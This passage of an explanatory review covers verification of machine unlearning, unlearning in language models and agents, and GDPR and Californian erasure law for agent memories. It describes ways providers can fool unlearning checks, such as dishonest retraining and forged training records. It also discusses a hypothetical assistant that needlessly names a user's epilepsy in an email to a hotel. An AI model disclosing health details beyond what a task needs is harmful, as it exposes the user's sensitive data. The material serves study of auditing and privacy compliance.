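*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two ways to cheat these checks. In dishonest retraining, the provider retrains without the forgotten data but picks its batches to imitate the original training. Where an original batch contained a forgotten example, the provider can substitute the most similar remaining example with the same label. Every recorded step is genuine, so a verifier who repeats the steps finds no error. In the faster method, the provider edits the old training record, much as Thudi and colleagues did, but also alters the recorded weights slightly so that the verifier doesn't recognize them.

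The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column gives the model's macro F1 score (out of 100) for recognising the images it was supposed to forget.

| What the provider did | Repeating the recorded steps | Chance of passing the marker test | Score on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old model | – | Almost 0% | 100 |
| Retrained honestly | Passes | 99.8% | 83.6 |
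| Retrained dishonestly | Passes with no error | 99.7% | 82.4–83.8 |
| Edited the old record | Passes if small errors are allowed | Almost 0% | 100 |

"Fragile" is too strong for these results. The provider that edited its record kept everything the model had learned, but the marker test would have exposed it. Dishonest retraining passed both checks, but the resulting model did about as well on the forgotten images as an honestly retrained one, so there is little sign that it kept anything specific to them. One variant scored slightly higher on handwritten digits (98.2 against 96.4). Dishonest retraining also took at least as long as honest retraining, so a provider would gain little from it. The experiments show that repeating the recorded steps can't reveal why the provider chose the batches used in them.

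Trusted hardware and cryptography can remove the tolerance that forgers rely on. Zhang and colleagues describe one system that retrains inside a protected part of the processor and another that produces a SNARK, a short proof that a program ran correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which don't reveal the training data, and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches. But even a perfect proof shows only that the provider made a model without Alice's data. The provider can still keep the old model, just as it can keep a copy of her code.

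### Unlearning in language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but verification is no easier for language models. Yu and colleagues cite three analyses from 2025 that found the usual tests of language-model unlearning can be misleading. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), published in November, still finds no verification method that is both widely applicable and accurate. It proposes examining a model's internal activity as it processes the forgotten examples, but notes that the person requesting unlearning rarely sees the model's internal state.

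Yu and colleagues identify a more basic problem: the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model learned its data. They study "local" methods, which use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on that data.

A model with a single weight w shows why order matters. Suppose it predicts wx when the right answer is y, so its squared error is (wx − y)². One step of gradient ascent changes the weight to

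w + 2ηx(wx − y)

Two models that learned the same data in different orders can end up with weights that differ by Δ. After one step, they differ by (1 + 2ηx²)Δ. If 2ηx² is 0.1, every step widens the gap by 10%, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with many weights.

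They then fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, varying when each model learned the one that taught it to refuse unsafe requests. They tried three common methods of making the models unlearn that dataset. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot least when it had learned the dataset last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the dataset came first but by only 2.9 when it came last. The effect on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

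An auditor who has seen a local method work on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another, even one trained on the same data. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for unlearning during training, such as SISA.

### Testing a model together with its memory

A model that seems to have forgotten something may behave differently inside an agent. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, using 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the answers, then used three methods to make each model forget ten of the authors. They tested the six resulting checkpoints, or saved versions of the models, both alone and with notes retrieved from Mem0.

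Each cell below gives the token F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100) without memory, then with it. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 on the authors to be forgotten and Qwen scored 43.6.

| Model and unlearning method | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 → 44.7 | 48.7 → 69.7 |
| Llama, KL minimisation | 47.9 → 45.9 | 50.4 → 71.2 |
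| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 27.0 → 32.1 | 34.4 → 46.9 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 → 22.0 | 32.0 → 52.6 |
| Qwen, KL minimisation | 16.8 → 30.1 | 19.1 → 48.8 |
| Qwen, negative preference optimisation | 21.9 → 27.5 | 24.7 → 51.6 |

Memory raised the score on forgotten authors in five of the six checkpoints. Lin and colleagues conclude that the memory restored access to the forgotten answers. But according to one of the paper's captions, it contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the scores must have risen for another reason. For example, notes about other authors may have prompted answers in the expected style.

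The sizes of the increases fit this explanation, since memory added about 22 points on average for the other authors but only 4 for the forgotten ones. But the one example the paper prints in detail suggests that some facts did return. With memory, the model correctly described an author's mother as a zoologist, which it hadn't done without memory. A model that had never learned about the ten authors would have helped settle the question, but the results don't include one.

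The experiment is better evidence that testing the weights alone can mislead. KL minimisation gave Qwen the lowest score on forgotten authors when the model was tested alone, but the same checkpoint scored highest of the three Qwen versions, at 36.9, when the agent had both memory and a search tool. Low scores can also mislead, because an agent may not answer. With only the search tool, Qwen left 24.5–58% of the questions about forgotten authors blank, which lowered its score without showing that it had forgotten anything.

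### Erasing weights and memory together

In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address how information erased from a model's weights or an agent's memory can return from the other, which they call backflow. If Alice's code remains in the weights, the model may repeat it in a conversation, and the agent may then store it as a new memory. A leftover memory can also put the code back in the model's context, and later training may return it to the weights.

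Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, cleans the memory first so that the agent can't retrieve the information while its weights are changing. It puts the unwanted records on a blocklist, follows the links to whatever the agent derived from them, and deletes the records and their embeddings. It then retrains the model to minimise

error on retained data + λ_F T² × (difference from a random model on forgotten data)

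The random model has the same design but untrained weights, so its predictions are spread over many possible words. λ_F sets the importance of forgetting, and T is a temperature that smooths the predictions. Wang and colleagues report that the method improved privacy by 24.8% on medical question sets while keeping accuracy above 90%.

Making a model uncertain doesn't necessarily meet the counterfactual standard. A model that had never learned Alice's code would probably say in a normal sentence that it didn't know the code, but one trained to imitate random output might respond so strangely that the questioner could tell the provider had removed something.

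The treatment of shared memories is a bigger weakness. The paper's formal definition requires removing every memory derived from the forgotten records, but its procedure counts the sources that support certain shared entries and deletes an entry only when none are left. Suppose such an entry came from two of Alice's messages, one about her door code and one about a dinner. Forgetting the first message lowers the count from two to one, so the entry stays, and its text may still include the code. An auditor who checked the system's tamper-evident log of deletions would find that every step had followed the procedure.

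## What does the right to erasure require once a memory has spread?

European law probably requires a company that runs an AI agent to erase every stored memory that still relates to the person who asked, including memories the agent wrote itself. The company must also tell anyone it passed the information to about the erasure. It doesn't have to undo what the agent did, or make the agent act as if it had never had the information. The law on trained models is unsettled. Judges worked out many of these rules in cases about exam scripts, phone directories and online pharmacies, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork.

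Suppose Alice asks her assistant to book a hotel room with a shower instead of a bath because she has epilepsy. The assistant emails the hotel about her condition and books the room. A month after the trip, Alice asks the company behind the assistant to erase what it knows about her epilepsy.

### The grounds for erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The company behind a consumer assistant is usually a controller, but if a hospital uses the same software for its patients, the hospital is usually the controller and the software company its processor.

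Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists them in a report on a joint investigation, the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
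- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Alice has a strong case. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and a consumer assistant will normally need her explicit consent to store it. She can withdraw that consent and argue that the company no longer needs the detail now that the trip is over. The company has a month to respond, or up to three if it tells her it needs longer.

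The company can refuse erasure only as far as it needs the data for one of five purposes: free expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair; and legal claims. These don't include making an assistant more helpful. National law can restrict the right further, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* notes for Ireland.

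Cost doesn't excuse a company from erasing the data in its own stores either. Article 17 mentions "reasonable steps", taking account of technology and cost, only where the controller has made the data public. If the assistant had posted Alice's condition on an open forum, the company would have to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants links and copies removed. The company must still erase the data from its own stores without undue delay. If it never recorded which memories came from which messages, it can't rely on "reasonable steps" to excuse the memories it fails to find.

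The GDPR doesn't require erasure requests to be made in a particular way, so a user who types "forget my epilepsy" into the chat may well have made one. Article 12 requires controllers to make the right easy to exercise, which weakens a company's possible objection that only its privacy form reaches the staff who handle requests.

In 2025, 32 authorities gathered answers from 764 controllers for the EDPB's report, and almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Most of the controllers had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years, so their procedures were largely untried. Some thought it was enough to let people delete an account or app, even though they kept the data in their internal systems. One considered emails out of scope by default. The survey wasn't about AI, and more than half of the respondents were public bodies, but removing an entry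 from an assistant's memory page while keeping the summary behind it is the same mistake as deleting an account while keeping its data.

The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines can be far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

### Telling the recipients

Article 19 requires a controller that erases or corrects data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Alice's assistant told the hotel about her condition, so the company has to tell the hotel about the erasure. If Alice asks, the company must also tell her who the recipients were.

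The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a chain of companies in *Proximus* (2022), in which a phone subscriber withdrew consent to appear in directories. The court held that a regulator can require a directory provider to inform both the operator that gave it the number and the companies it passed the number to. Where several controllers rely on the same consent, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. This would help Alice if an agent passed a detail about her through several services, since she may not know that most of them exist.

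Article 19 requires the company to inform the hotel of the erasure. The hotel is also a controller, so it has to decide what its own obligations and exceptions are. The company can't inform recipients unless the agent keeps a record of what it disclosed and to whom.

### Correcting a false or poisoned memory

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. Under Article 5, the controller must also take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, whether or not anyone has asked. If a stranger's email planted the claim that Alice has epilepsy, the company should correct or erase the claim and the summaries that repeat it, even though an attacker caused the error. A planted memory may also count as a personal data breach, because the definition includes unlawful alteration. The company would then have to notify its regulator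 within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

These rules protect people, so they don't cover every poisoned memory. Alice can have "Alice prefers this supplier" corrected because it is about her, but the rules don't give her that right over "This supplier is reliable."

Whether a record is accurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice explained that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a security log stating that the agent stored a false claim on Monday is accurate, and Article 16 doesn't require the company to remove it. The company can't rely on this reasoning if the agent can still retrieve the claim as a fact about Alice. An old address marked with an end date can also be accurate, but the company still needs a reason to keep it.

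### When a derived memory is personal data

Article 17 covers a summary, inference or embedding only if it is itself personal data. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the facts about applicants in Dutch officials' notes on residence permit applications were personal data, but the legal analysis of those facts was not. The court took a broader view in *Nowak*, where it held that both an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Opinions and assessments can qualify as well as facts, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

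An inference about health can also receive the stricter protection given to health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that customers' orders for pharmacy medicines were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. A note that Alice needs a room with a shower suggests very little by itself, but it could reveal epilepsy if it is stored with a record of her seizure medication.

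An embedding of Alice's message is almost certainly personal data for a company that keeps it under her account. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) observes that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it. The same embedding may not be personal data for another holder. In *SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for every holder. It depends partly on whether the holder could realistically identify the person. A database host that sees only unlabelled embeddings might therefore argue that it holds no personal data, but that argument is weaker if someone can reconstruct names from them.

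Even when the law covers an inference, people have limited power over it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European case law gives people weaker rights over conclusions about them than over the data they supplied. They proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance and letting people challenge unreasonable ones. If the assistant guessed from Alice's shopping that she had epilepsy, she could probably have the guess erased, but making the company correct it would be harder because the company could reply that an estimate isn't a statement of fact.

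The law therefore requires the company to erase a different set of records from the descendants of Alice's message. Her request concerns information about her epilepsy, so it also covers a second message in which she repeated that information. The company need not erase a shopping list that contains nothing about her health, even if the agent wrote it with her message in its context. If the company erases every descendant to be safe, the GDPR's duty to protect data against accidental loss is a good reason to rebuild the memories it did not have to erase.

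### When a trained model holds personal data

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Article 64(2) request re AI model processing* (2024), which prompted the EDPB's opinion, recorded that national authorities disagreed on key issues about AI models.

The EDPB holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so a regulator has to examine each model. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training set, or obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

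If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. On those criteria, a regulator is very unlikely to order a company to destroy a large model because of one hotel guest's epilepsy. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, even if the training was unlawful.

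The opinion probably doesn't cover Alice's case. It deals with the consequences of unlawful training, but she may have validly agreed to training and changed her mind later. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. However, if the weights still contain her information, storing them is a continuing use of it. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), an expert study that the EDPB published, says that erasure involves deleting both the training data and its influence on the model. That is technically difficult, and nobody outside the company could readily verify it.

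### What regulators have said about agents

Four authorities published texts on agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to the law firm Egemenoglu's summary, *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. The most useful on memory is *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 guide from the Spanish authority, the AEPD. It suggests analysing an agent as if a human assistant or an outside travel agency were doing the same job. If an agency kept a file on a client's epilepsy, the GDPR would still apply even if an employee had written the file in their own words.

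The AEPD states that developers must design memory from the start so that people can access, correct and erase what it holds about them, in logs as well as working memory. The AEPD describes designs ranging from one large store to separate memories for each purpose, case and user, and warns that information given for one purpose should not surface in another. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* reports that the AEPD guide's duty to locate data also covers prompts and intermediate steps, because otherwise the organisation can't answer an erasure request. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* says organisations should catalogue their agents' memories so that they can search them and erase entries.

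These recommendations amount to a legal argument for provenance records, although guidance doesn't bind courts. The UK regulator's January 2026 report carries less weight because it explicitly isn't guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*).

### One health detail in seven places

The table applies these rules to Alice's request, assuming she uses a consumer assistant in the EU. "The company" means the company that runs the assistant.

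| Record | Who is responsible | What they must probably do | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | The company | Erase it, including copies in logs and indexes | How long backups can wait |
| Summary | The company | Delete it, or rewrite it without the epilepsy | How thoroughly to check the rewrite for hints |
| Embedding | The company; a database host is usually its processor | Erase it and have the host do the same | Whether destroying an encryption key is enough |
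| Learned procedure | The company | Erase any rule about Alice that rests on her condition | A general rule learned partly from her trip |
| Trained weights | Whoever trained the model | Delete her chat from the training data and leave it out of future training | Whether to filter, unlearn or retrain |
| Sent email | The company for its copy, the hotel for the one it received | Erase the company's copy and tell the hotel | Whether the company or Alice counts as the sender |
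| Completed booking | The hotel and any booking site | Erase the health note, but keep records that tax law requires | How long to keep the note in case of a dispute |

Half of the authorities in the EDPB's investigation raised concerns about backups. The board accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, since it has to stay intact to be useful after an attack. In that case the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again when it restores the data. The board says it may issue further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

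Cryptographic erasure probably satisfies Article 17 if every copy of the key is gone, because nobody could then realistically read the data. But in *Nowak* the Court of Justice described erasing an exam script as destroying it, so a strict regulator could ask why the encrypted file still exists. Regulators are right to be suspicious of substitutes for deletion, because the EDPB found that some controllers claiming to anonymise data had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes.

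The learned procedure is the hardest memory to classify. The rule "Book Alice rooms with showers" affects how the agent treats her, so it relates to her even though it never mentions epilepsy. If the agent serves many customers and has learned to ask every hotel about its bathrooms, that rule doesn't relate to Alice in content, purpose or effect. The company can probably keep it, though a regulator might disagree if the company had no right to learn from her trip.

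Alice asked for the booking, but the assistant chose to name her condition in the email when "a room with a shower, please" would have been enough. That makes it harder for the company to disclaim responsibility by saying it only passed on her message. Other organisations in the chain can also be responsible. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that a service which processes personal data to help the agent function is typically a processor, while an agent's access to another organisation's register may be an exchange between two controllers. A model provider that only answers the company's requests would usually be a processor, but if it also trains on the chats for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that training.

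Nobody has to reverse the booking. Alice has already stayed at the hotel, and the right to erasure applies to data.

### Other people's data and self-hosted agents

Agents collect information about people who have never used them. If Alice tells her assistant that her brother Ben has epilepsy, Ben has the same right to erasure as she does, and Alice can't give explicit consent for him. The company may also have to tell Ben that it holds this information, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort.

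In practice Ben will struggle to use this right. He doesn't know that the memory exists, and the company may be unable to tell which "Ben" he is among millions of accounts. Searching all its users' memories for him would intrude on everybody else. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone, but Ben can help by naming Alice's account. The company would then have to remove his health detail from her assistant, perhaps against her wishes. There is no settled way to weigh his privacy against the usefulness of her private notes.

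The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. If Alice runs an open-source agent on her own computer to manage her family's appointments, she has no duty to answer an erasure request from Ben. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that host the model or store her backups, so they are still subject to the law. The Court of Justice held in *Ryneš* (2014) that a home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. An agent that Alice uses for her freelance work would fall outside it too. She would then be the controller and would have to meet every duty described above without a legal department. A developer who only publishes the software and never receives any data is probably not a controller.

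### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. The order covered consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements ruled out storing their data. A district judge upheld the order in June.

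OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it returned to deleting them within 30 days. It still had to keep some data from April to September. If Alice had deleted a chat about her epilepsy that July, it would have disappeared from her account, but a copy would have remained in a separate store and might have stayed there after 26 September.

A European user could have challenged this. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, and OpenAI was defending itself against one. The main question would have been whether the company needed to keep everyone's deleted chats for that defense, when most of them were unrelated to newspapers. The order ended before a European court had ruled on this.

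A legal hold doesn't entitle the agent to keep using the memory. When a controller can lawfully refuse erasure, the EDPB expects it to limit the harm, for example by restricting use of the data or moving it to a separate system. The company could remove the record of Alice's epilepsy from everything the agent can search and keep a sealed copy for the court. A hold conflicts more sharply with cryptographic erasure, because destroying the key could amount to destroying evidence. An operator that expects legal holds would need to be able to suspend erasure, and users should know that it can.

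### Can a company keep audit records after erasure?

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability principle, a controller must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. A company that erases every trace of Alice's epilepsy, including the erasure request, may be unable to show that it did so.

The company has good reasons to keep some records. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and gives software that automatically generates proof of deletion as an example of good practice. The company also needs its list of past erasure requests whenever it restores a backup. Records also help to settle disputes about what an agent did. Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments, such as a purchase, must stay traceable to the stored information that authorised them. If the hotel claimed that Alice had asked for an expensive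 adapted room, the company might need evidence of her actual request, and the exception for legal claims could allow the company to keep it.

However, a full audit trail can be a second copy of the memory. A log that contains every prompt still mentions Alice's epilepsy. Even a log without the text could show that she once disclosed a health condition and which bookings it affected. The AEPD treats logs both as a safeguard, because they make actions traceable, and as a potential form of "hyper-surveillance". Accountability isn't one of the five exceptions to the right to erasure. A company could argue that it falls under the exception for legal obligations under EU law, because Article 5(2) requires it. But if that justified keeping content, any controller could avoid erasure by calling its database an audit log.

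The objection is convincing about content but much less so about the fact of deletion. A company can show that it erased data by recording a random record number, the date, the legal ground, the systems covered and the result. It can store these details apart from the agent, limit who sees them and delete them after a fixed period. With only these details, however, an investigator could no longer reconstruct exactly why the agent emailed the hotel, and a company that deletes quickly may destroy evidence of its own mistakes. An open dispute or security incident can justify keeping more for a while, but the possibility of a future one is a poor reason to keep everyone's data.

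Append-only logs are especially hard to reconcile with the right to erasure, because their value depends on nobody being able to remove an entry. The Court of Justice may clarify how far the right applies to permanent records in a case about a Belgian diocese's baptism register, which the EDPB listed in February 2026 as awaiting judgment. Until it rules, developers would do well to keep personal details out of append-only logs.

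### California and the US orders to delete models

California's Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion, but a narrower one, which covers only personal information that a business above a certain size collected from the consumer. The Act counts inferences as personal information, but a business could argue that it generated an inference itself rather than collecting it from Alice. She would have a stronger case for deleting the summary, because it restates what she typed.

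In California, the business must tell its service providers to delete the data. It must also tell any third parties to which it sold the data, or supplied it for targeted advertising, to do the same. The hotel would normally fall into neither group, since Alice directed the disclosure, so California has no clear equivalent of the European duty to notify the hotel. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, but it doesn't cover an assistant that Alice uses directly.

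California is clearer than the EU on some technical points. Since 2025, the Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Its regulations let a business leave data in a backup until the backup is restored or next used commercially. They also require businesses to keep records of requests and responses for at least 24 months, which largely settles whether a business can keep an audit record of the request itself.

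The strongest American precedents for erasing derived data come from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos, the models it had developed with users' images, and the face embeddings of users who had not given express consent. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had allegedly collected from children without parental consent.

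The 2023 case against Amazon is closer still to agent memory because it involved transcripts, a simple kind of derived memory. The US government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa recordings, the company failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon paid $25 million to settle this and other allegations.

These cases show that an American regulator can get companies to delete embeddings and models as well as original files. Because the cases were settlements, no court ruled on how far this power extends. Deletion was a penalty for broken promises and unlawful collection, and the cases give an individual like Alice no right to demand that a company delete a model.

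### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would amend the definition of personal data to say that information isn't personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person. This could help a database host that holds only unlabelled embeddings. It would do little for the company that runs Alice's assistant, because the company knows whose account the embeddings belong to.

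Another change would require developers to remove sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it. An output filter might then be enough for a model whose trained weights encode Alice's epilepsy.

The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to change the definition. The head of the Spanish authority later called for stronger guarantees than the package contains and clearer conditions for training on personal data, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*. The proposals won't change anyone's duties unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them, and the final text may differ from the Commission's.
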